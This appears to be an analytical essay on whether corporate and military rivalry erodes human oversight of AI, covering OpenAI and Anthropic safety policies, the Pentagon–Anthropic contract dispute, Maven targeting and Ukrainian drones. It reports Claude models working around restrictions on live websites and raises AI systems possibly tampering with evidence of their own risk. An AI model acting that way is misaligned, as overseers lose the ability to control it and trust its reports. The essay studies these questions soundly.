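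OpenAI slowed down while its main rival, Anthropic, carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. Less than three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did so, but only briefly and just after an embarrassing failure. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that a company would slow down for months because of a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

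The episode also shows how much a company can decide for itself. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached it, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then some of Astra's training and testing met the new security requirements, while much of the rest remained paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. OpenAI was judging its own model against safeguards it was also designing, and no outside authority decided when work could resume.

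In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This made the tests safer but perhaps less realistic, so the company may have gained more control over its models while learning less about how they behave.

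According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also finished building an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to find at least as many weaknesses in the company's defences against biological and chemical weapons as hundreds of outside volunteers had found in total.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a much more expensive restraint, although it had decided in February not to promise a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

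However, during a pause in releases, Anthropic could still develop stronger models and use them for its own research, where customers and outside researchers can't see them.

### When outsiders look inside

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at some of that internal work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

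Faster research can, but need not, reduce oversight. If a company's models improve twice as fast while its safety staff work at the same pace, the staff have half as long to study each improvement. Anthropic also anticipates in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind the company's own judgements of risk. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the systems they were assessing had tampered with the evidence.

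Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, whether observed or expected, if AI probably caused much of it. On 10 November the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic acknowledged the acceleration within days of METR's assessment, but we can't tell whether METR's work prompted the decision.

The assessment also contains the clearest case of rivalry limiting what outsiders can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the public can't see the evidence that METR saw, and has to rely on METR's judgement.

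Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access. These evaluators could detect a fall in oversight much sooner than someone reading the company's announcements. They would be less useful if they could not report what they saw, or if the company could ignore them.

### Was rivalry to blame?

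Anthropic's explanation for its February rewrite is direct evidence that rivalry mattered, but a company may prefer to blame competitors for a change it wanted anyway. In the policy, Anthropic also gives a more ordinary reason for dropping precise rules: AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in advance how it will test for each danger. Both reasons could be genuine.

It is disputed whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denies this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas now share responsibility for the work, but OpenAI says that the team still exists and that these people report to the company's head of safety.

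Even if the Financial Times is right, competition may not explain the change. OpenAI reportedly called it streamlining ahead of its first sale of shares to the public, and investors might want a simpler organisation whether or not it had competitors. But OpenAI needs investors' money partly to keep up with its competitors, so it may be impossible to separate the influence of investors from that of competition.

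The business scholar Victor Frimpong tried to study the effect of competition more systematically in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. For each company, the paper covers what ethics bodies it had, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could get a worrying project delayed, and what happened in the end.

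All four companies had visible ethics rules and safety teams, but Frimpong concluded that these had less power than their prominence suggested. Many of the teams could only advise. As competition increased, they had less time for review, and responsibility was sometimes spread across so many departments that nobody could settle a dispute. Frimpong called this "ethics suppression". Unlike "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, it may occur even when people sincerely believe in the principles but can't stop a launch.

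This is a useful description of how oversight could weaken without anyone abolishing it, but it is much less convincing as evidence that competition is the cause. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes about ethics or safety. These cases can help describe how oversight weakens, but they can't show how much more often it weakens when competition is strong. For that, Frimpong would have needed some companies with little competition, or some that had competed hard without such disputes.

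The timing also weakens the case that competition eroded oversight at Google. Much of that case rests on the dismissals of two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots. Google already had competitors in AI research, but it may have dismissed them because it disliked their criticism. Frimpong found less visible conflict over ethics at Microsoft but still treated the company as exposed to the same risk.

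Frimpong acknowledged several limits. The study uses only public material, with no interviews or internal records, and one person did all the coding, so another researcher might have emphasised different events. It aimed to develop a theory rather than measure a causal effect. A stronger test would follow the same company over time and compare, for instance, how many days its safety staff had to test each model before and after a rival's launch.

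### Did the less careful companies win?

Companies can make a lot of money by moving fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and would need ever better models to justify their valuations. This evidence shows why a company might be tempted to cut oversight, but not that doing so would help it beat a company that did not.

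Amodei argues that caution can be an advantage. In what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top", talented people join a company because of a responsible practice, and its rivals copy the practice to recruit such people too. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that almost every time a few have done so, other companies have become much more interested in the practice.

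In this case, competition favours oversight because job applicants prefer companies that practise it. The evidence comes from Amodei, who heads a company that benefits from the story, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. It would be more convincing if the companies that had lost recruits confirmed it. Applicants can also reward only the practices they know about, so their preferences may encourage published policies more than careful work that outsiders don't see.

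Anthropic's success is hard to reconcile with the prediction that careful companies shrink. It has long been regarded as the most safety-focused of the major laboratories, and by August 2026 Axios was calling it one of the two leaders. But it might have grown for other reasons, and it weakened its main promise as it grew. The November pause will be a better test, because Anthropic will lose customers if buyers care more about having the newest model than about how carefully its maker works. Days after the pause began, the result was not yet known.

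For companies, the prediction that oversight fell is half right. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened what they promise to do if a rival is careless, but in practice they monitored their models more closely in late 2026 than they had that spring. There is good evidence that rivalry caused the weaker promises, because Anthropic gave it as the reason and OpenAI wrote it into a clause. The evidence that rivalry caused the failures in practice is weak, and there is no good evidence that either company gained ground on its rivals by cutting oversight.

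### The Pentagon's rules and its hurry

The Pentagon also has a written policy on human oversight of autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Both the 2012 original and the January 2023 revision require weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment just by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

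The core requirement therefore didn't weaken between 2012 and 2023, although drones and AI improved greatly. But "appropriate levels" is a flexible phrase, so practice can change while the wording stays the same. If a commander who once approved each target now approves a whole area for an afternoon, the armed forces may still be following the directive.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive everything except the legal part of the review in cases of "urgent military need".

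This waiver is the closest military equivalent to OpenAI's clause about rivals, and it is looser. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system, tell the public that it is lowering its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the competitor's. The Pentagon requires only an urgent need, whether or not it arises from a rival's progress. However, the waiver applies to a review process and doesn't by itself remove people from decisions to fire weapons.

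The AI strategy that Hegseth announced in January 2026 puts more weight on speed. It treats military AI as a race and accepts the risks of imperfectly aligned AI on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly are greater. The strategy therefore openly cites rivalry as a reason to accept less certainty about how AI will behave. It also created a board to remove obstacles that can waive internal requirements not set by law. Later that year, in a dispute with Anthropic, the government refused any restrictions on using the company's models in autonomous weapons.

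But the strategy is a plan to adopt AI quickly, and an army can do that while people keep checking targets. To show that oversight fell, we would need to know what happened once the systems were in use.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 should have provided some of that evidence. American forces used Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

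That is one target every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer because many people can check targets at once. If 50 officers each worked a twelve-hour shift and checked different targets, they could spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Planners may also have examined some targets long before the war. The number of strikes shows that Maven made the armed forces faster, but we can't work out how much review each target received without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when.

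One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports, based on US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for oversight:

- If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer with plenty of time might have approved the strike too, unless they had a newer source to compare it with.
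- If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, then people were checking, but the checks had no power to stop the attack.
- If officers approved the target because they trusted the machine, then human review existed on paper and had stopped working. This would be a military version of Hendrycks's central scenario, in which people stop checking an AI that has performed well.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a person did make the final decision, they may not have had the time, information and freedom to refuse.

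The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. An AI-enabled system helped American forces choose targets at great speed, and one strike in the same war killed children at a school. It has not been established whether the system proposed the school as a target, or whether a slower process would have spared the school.

Rivalry is a particularly weak explanation here. Nobody has shown that the United States sped up its targeting because Iran had automated its own. Commanders want to hit missile launchers before they move or fire, and would want to even if the enemy had no AI. This is still competition, since the enemy is trying to win, but it differs from the process in "Automated Warfare", in which two armies each remove people from decisions because the other has.

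### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine offers better evidence of a gain. Russian forces jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so Ukrainian developers have built drones that can steer themselves over the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need nearly seven ordinary drones for each hit, but only one or two that steer themselves.

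A gain that large would give any army a strong reason to copy the idea. Oversight is only partly lost, because in the usual case a person still picks the target but can't call off the attack once the drone has taken over. That could matter a great deal if a civilian walks into view during those last seconds. But a pilot whose link has been jammed can't call off the attack either, so the fair comparison is between a drone nobody can control and one that at least flies towards the target somebody chose.

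The evidence that rivalry weakened oversight is clearer in Ukraine than in Iran, because an enemy caused this change. But the enemy did so by cutting the connection between people and their weapons, rather than by automating first. To show that a rival's automation was the reason, we would need evidence such as a Russian order to stop reviewing targets because Ukrainian drones had become too fast. Armies have little reason to publish such an order, and a general might cite the enemy's progress to justify a change that mainly saved staff.

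The rivalry with China has had a more visible effect on civilian rules. The Internet Governance Project (2026), like Abiri, describes Americans citing the rivalry to argue against safety rules for companies, but that argument does not concern who approves a military strike. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use them. The agreement was only a statement, with no way to check that either side was keeping to it.

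### What secrecy hides

Outsiders learned within weeks that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and they could soon read the company's description of what it was changing. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public, but METR could see it and report that it had been withheld. For information about the Minab strike, outsiders have had to rely on unnamed officials, a supplier defending its product, and the head of another company, who didn't know whether that company's model was involved.

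The setting with fewer known cases of weakened oversight may have more real ones, because outsiders may learn of a smaller share of them. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders learn of about 80 per cent of the cases in which companies cut oversight, but only 10 per cent of those in which armies do. If they knew of four cases among companies and one among armies, the best estimate would be five real cases for companies and ten for armies.

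Secrecy also hides restraint. If an officer prevents a disaster by rejecting a target that the software proposed, the public is unlikely to hear about it, whereas a strike that kills children at a school is reported around the world. An army might also keep a rule limiting its weapons secret so that the enemy can't exploit it. We therefore can't make up for the missing evidence by assuming that whatever armies hide is bad.

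The available evidence does not show that human oversight has fallen across armed forces, although drones in Ukraine now handle part of the attack that pilots used to control. Rivalry is a stated reason for the Pentagon's hurry and a clear cause of the change in Ukraine, but there is no good evidence that any army stopped reviewing targets because its enemy had automated. The prediction about gaining ground has more support here than it did for companies, because self-steering drones hit their targets far more often. Maven's speed adds little support, since striking 1,000 targets in a day is an advantage only if they are the right ones.

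## What changes when the same companies supply both markets and armies?

In the United States, the leading AI companies compete for commercial customers while also working for the armed forces, so the corporate and military races involve some of the same competitors. For example, the Maven system that American forces used against Iran reportedly ran Claude, a model that companies also use to write emails and software.

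*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

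Shared suppliers can bring the pace of commercial competition into the armed forces. According to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, the Pentagon wants to deploy its suppliers' latest models about 30 days after their public release. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promising to "match the velocity of America's AI industry". If competition leads a company to release a new model every three months, the armed forces would change models just as often and never have a long record of how any one model behaves.

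The state can also put pressure on the companies. In 2026 the American government was a customer, supplied arguments against regulation, and could stop a model's release.

### Every lawful use

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude under these terms since 2024. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. While the terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it did not then treat the limits as a security risk.

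In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

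Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then extended the demand to all the Pentagon's AI contracts, requiring "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. As Defense One (2026) explained, AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force, not a higher one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

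Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

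Hegseth had relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic under one of those laws. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon was using it. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

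The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

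On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

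### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Google followed in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

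OpenAI published some of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known mainly from reporting by The Information, summarised in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

| | Terms Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | Few restrictions beyond the two limits | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
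| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not direct weapons by itself where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans | The AI is not meant for mass surveillance at home |
| **The company's control in use** | None once the Pentagon has the model | OpenAI runs its own safety systems and keeps the model in the cloud | Google must help adjust safety settings when the government asks, and has no veto over lawful decisions |

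As written, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids, and that policy permits some weapons that pick their own targets. OpenAI says the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to them as they stood when OpenAI signed. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that OpenAI's claims about its protection against mass surveillance appear misleading at best.

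In practice, OpenAI may have kept more control than Anthropic had. It runs the model itself, can check how the Pentagon uses it, and has security-cleared staff involved. Because the model runs only in the cloud, it can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link. But it could still suggest a thousand targets a day to officers at a headquarters, which the contract allows. It is hard to say whether loose limits that the supplier can enforce are better than strict ones that it can't.

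With more suppliers, any one company's refusal matters less. Michael told CNBC that relying on a single partner had been "irresponsible" and that the Pentagon now had "diversity of supply". Suppose each company independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing some dangerous use. The chance that every company refuses falls from 50 per cent with one supplier to about 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. Because the Pentagon needs only one company to agree, the companies can preserve a limit only if they all refuse. The fish farmers in Alexander's story had the same difficulty with their pact to filter.

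### Did the Pentagon select against restraint?

Hendrycks expected an AI with fewer side-constraints to do better than one with more. Anthropic kept two constraints and lost its Pentagon work to companies with looser terms. The Pentagon seems to have selected against a side-constraint.

But the two courts disagree about what the Pentagon was selecting against. If the California court is right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising the government, and a company that quietly insisted on the same limits might have kept its contract. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", and so was selecting against the limits themselves. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and it got a contract within hours. This supports the California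 court's view, but OpenAI's written limits are less strict than Anthropic's, which makes the evidence weaker.

The limits on Claude were promises made by the customer, whereas Hendrycks's side-constraints would be part of the AI itself. The Pentagon therefore selected among contracts rather than AI designs. It accepted "never break the law", which Hendrycks gave as an example of a responsible constraint, but objected to a supplier adding restrictions beyond the law.

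OpenAI's contract papers provide a better example of a buyer selecting for a trait in the AI itself. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it, but even on that account the Pentagon asked for it.

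The Pentagon had a reasonable motive for asking. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to sort out the problem. But a low refusal rate is a poor test of a model. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests and refuses 208, 200 by mistake and 8 because they are dangerous. If retraining removes all the mistaken refusals and 6 of the 8 justified ones, the rate falls from about 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The buyer would see a great improvement and might never notice that the model now complies with six dangerous requests.

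#### Whose oversight?

The dispute was partly about who should oversee military AI. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* took the government's side, arguing that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, Anthropic's managers shouldn't decide how the military fights because they don't answer to the public.

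Michael gave a practical version of this objection. He said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask. That offer would be of little use to officers with eight minutes before a missile lands. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael feared that the company might disable its software.

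These are good reasons for an army not to let a supplier approve each operation, but weaker reasons to reject a fixed ban, which the army can follow without consulting the supplier. A ban on autonomous warfare would also have kept an officer in the decision. The Pentagon's demand removed an outside check on the armed forces. It did not necessarily remove the people inside them, but whether those people keep checking depends on the Pentagon's own rules.

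#### More than a lost sale

Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is about all an ordinary customer can do, but Hegseth also tried to make Anthropic's other customers leave.

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI a year, 1 per cent of it to the armed forces and 30 per cent to businesses that also work for them. Losing the armed forces as a customer would cost it $100 million in annual sales. If the state could make those businesses stop buying too, the company would lose $3.1 billion, 31 times as much. These figures are illustrative, but Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation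 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court held that Hegseth had no authority to ban all business with Anthropic. The designation the appeals court upheld is narrower and concerns the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them.

The attempt didn't make Anthropic shrink, and the government still wanted its products. By April, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and White House officials were discussing how to work together on it. A supplier can apparently keep some of its limits when the state badly needs its model, though one with an ordinary model might not be able to.

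The episode may have more effect as a warning to other companies. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A company that gives in for this reason is acting out of fear of being selected against. Four technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacity.

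Google's terms are more permissive than those OpenAI had agreed two months earlier, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Two contracts with different companies don't establish a trend, though the difference would fit a gradual weakening of suppliers' limits. Google also still turned down some military work. In February, it left a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

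It is also uncertain how much of the Pentagon's demand came from rivalry with other states. Hegseth's strategy opens with the goal of global AI dominance, but in February he mostly objected to a company having a say in military decisions, and a state with no rivals might object to that too.

### China as a reason not to regulate

Fear of a foreign rival can also weaken oversight of companies that never sell anything to an army. Abiri calls the reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than any safety rule could. In 2025, for instance, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. In March of that year, OpenAI had told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was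 "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Pressure to loosen the rules can come from the companies themselves, without any request from the military. They warn politicians about China, politicians relax or block the rules, and the companies then compete with one another under fewer restraints.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions the belief depends on: that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that safety rules greatly slow companies, and that a country without such rules would be safer overall.

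Whether a country's lead in AI survives regulation depends on whether the rules delay releases or slow research. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a new law makes them test every model for a month before release. Their lead falls to five months and stays there. If the law instead slowed their research by 10 per cent, the lead would shrink by a month every ten months and disappear after five years. Opponents of regulation often speak as if every rule slowed research.

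Abiri relies partly on environmental law to argue about how rules affect industry, saying that pollution standards helped create electric-car makers such as Tesla and China's BYD without destroying the car industry. A research review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is encouraging, though a delay of a few months may matter more in AI than in car-making.

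Abiri disputes the third assumption, arguing that deregulation would help spread tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control. A country gains little security from a lead in AI if its own companies sell dangerous tools to everyone. But American rules would not stop a foreign company from developing such tools independently, so this argument is strongest for abilities that others would get by copying American models.

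#### Is there a race at all?

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites, challenges the idea of an AI arms race that only one side can win. Scharre had also warned that talk of an arms race can create dangers of its own.

*The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) makes the accusation more bluntly, calling the argument about China "a self-serving con". Hyams writes that Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and advance largely by training on the outputs of American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. The administration that warns about China has also allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China again. Hyams, a former technology executive, also has a stake in the argument, as a board member of a political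 group that campaigns for AI safety rules.

The chip sales show that the policy is inconsistent, but the danger may still be real, even if the people warning of it benefit from the warning. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, report that some analysts fear a state with much better AI might find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter that state. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is wrong, a lead of a few months could be decisive, so it would matter very much which country had it.

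People who fear a Chinese lead need not support deregulation. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that democracies need to stay ahead of China and should limit its access to advanced chips. A country that protects its lead by slowing its rival can then give up some of that lead to work on safety. In January 2026 Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and the next month he refused the Pentagon's terms. He fears a Chinese lead but rejects the conclusion that American companies must therefore give the state whatever it asks for.

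Krasodomski (2026) says in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take the warning Anthropic issued that September seriously, but not use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

### When the state stops a release

A state worried about powerful AI can also hold companies back. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an example from the summer of 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

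On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

An administration that spoke constantly of beating China took two of the country's best models off the market, which suggests that national rivalry doesn't always make AI development faster. It also shows that a government can make its own companies stop.

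The effect on competition depends on which companies have to stop. If every leading American company gives the government the same 30 days, none of them falls behind another. If one company has to withdraw its models while the others keep selling, its customers can switch to them, so the safety measure also acts as a commercial penalty. Companies might therefore learn to avoid either danger or the government's displeasure.

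Outsiders can't easily tell which lesson companies should draw from the government's actions. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details about its testing framework. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, but this does not show that it had the same motive in June. Without published criteria, a company can't know what would make a model acceptable, and the public can't check whether officials applied the same standard to everyone.

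### One industry, two kinds of buyer

Shared suppliers make it harder to separate evidence about business from evidence about war. If commercial pressure leads a company to test a model less thoroughly, the armed forces may receive a model with the same flaws a month later. A change that the Pentagon demands can also end up in products for everyone else, though companies can limit this by making separate versions, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov model. In the United States, at least, AI companies are partly competing to build what the armed forces will use.

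The buyers are still very different. A bank that dislikes Claude's terms can buy another model. The American government did that too, but it also did three things no bank could do. It tried to stop other businesses from dealing with Anthropic, threatened to compel the company to supply its product, and later made it withdraw two models from sale. These actions don't much resemble selection by war either, since no enemy had shown on the battlefield that Anthropic's two limits were a handicap.

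The government demanded fewer restrictions on its own use of AI and more say over what companies released to everybody else. Both demands increased the state's control, so they do not fit a simple decline in oversight either. They fit Boudry's picture of states as breeders who want obedient AI better than they fit Hendrycks's prediction that selfish AI will spread.

But if an AI obeys the state completely, its safety depends on the people giving the orders. Under the terms Anthropic wanted, an official who planned to use Claude for mass surveillance would have had to break a contract with a company that might find out and object. Under a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", the official would mainly need a lawyer to say the plan was legal.

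## Would the same remedies work for companies and for states?

If the same pressure erodes oversight in business and in war, whatever relieves it in one should relieve it in the other. A law that fined banks for no longer reviewing their AI's loan decisions would give each bank less reason to fear that its rivals would stop. Two armies could promise in a treaty to keep reviewing their AI's decisions, but nobody could fine an army for breaking that promise.

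A remedy that works for companies might fail between states, even if both face the same pressure, because nobody can apply it to a state. That failure could make competition between states more dangerous, but it would not show that business and war are different kinds of competition.

### What Hendrycks proposed in 2023

Hendrycks closed his 2023 paper with three suggestions: support research on AI safety, give AIs no rights for the next several decades, and cooperate internationally to "extinguish competitive pressures". He asked both corporations and nations to cooperate.

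The safety research would make AIs easier to inspect and restrain. One idea is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks each action an AI considers and blocks the immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. Another is to use neural networks to search other neural networks for signs of deception. A company or an army can adopt these techniques without waiting for its rivals, but it may adopt only the ones that suit it. An army, for example, would welcome a module that stops a weapon from firing on friendly troops, but might remove one that delays firing near civilians.

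Withholding rights from AIs would keep people able to switch them off and decide which ones spread. Hendrycks also advised against building AIs that can suffer. Any that turned out to be able to suffer anyway would have no legal protection for decades. Legislatures and courts could fairly easily withhold rights from companies' AIs. Armies hardly need such a policy, since they have no reason to give their weapons a right to exist.

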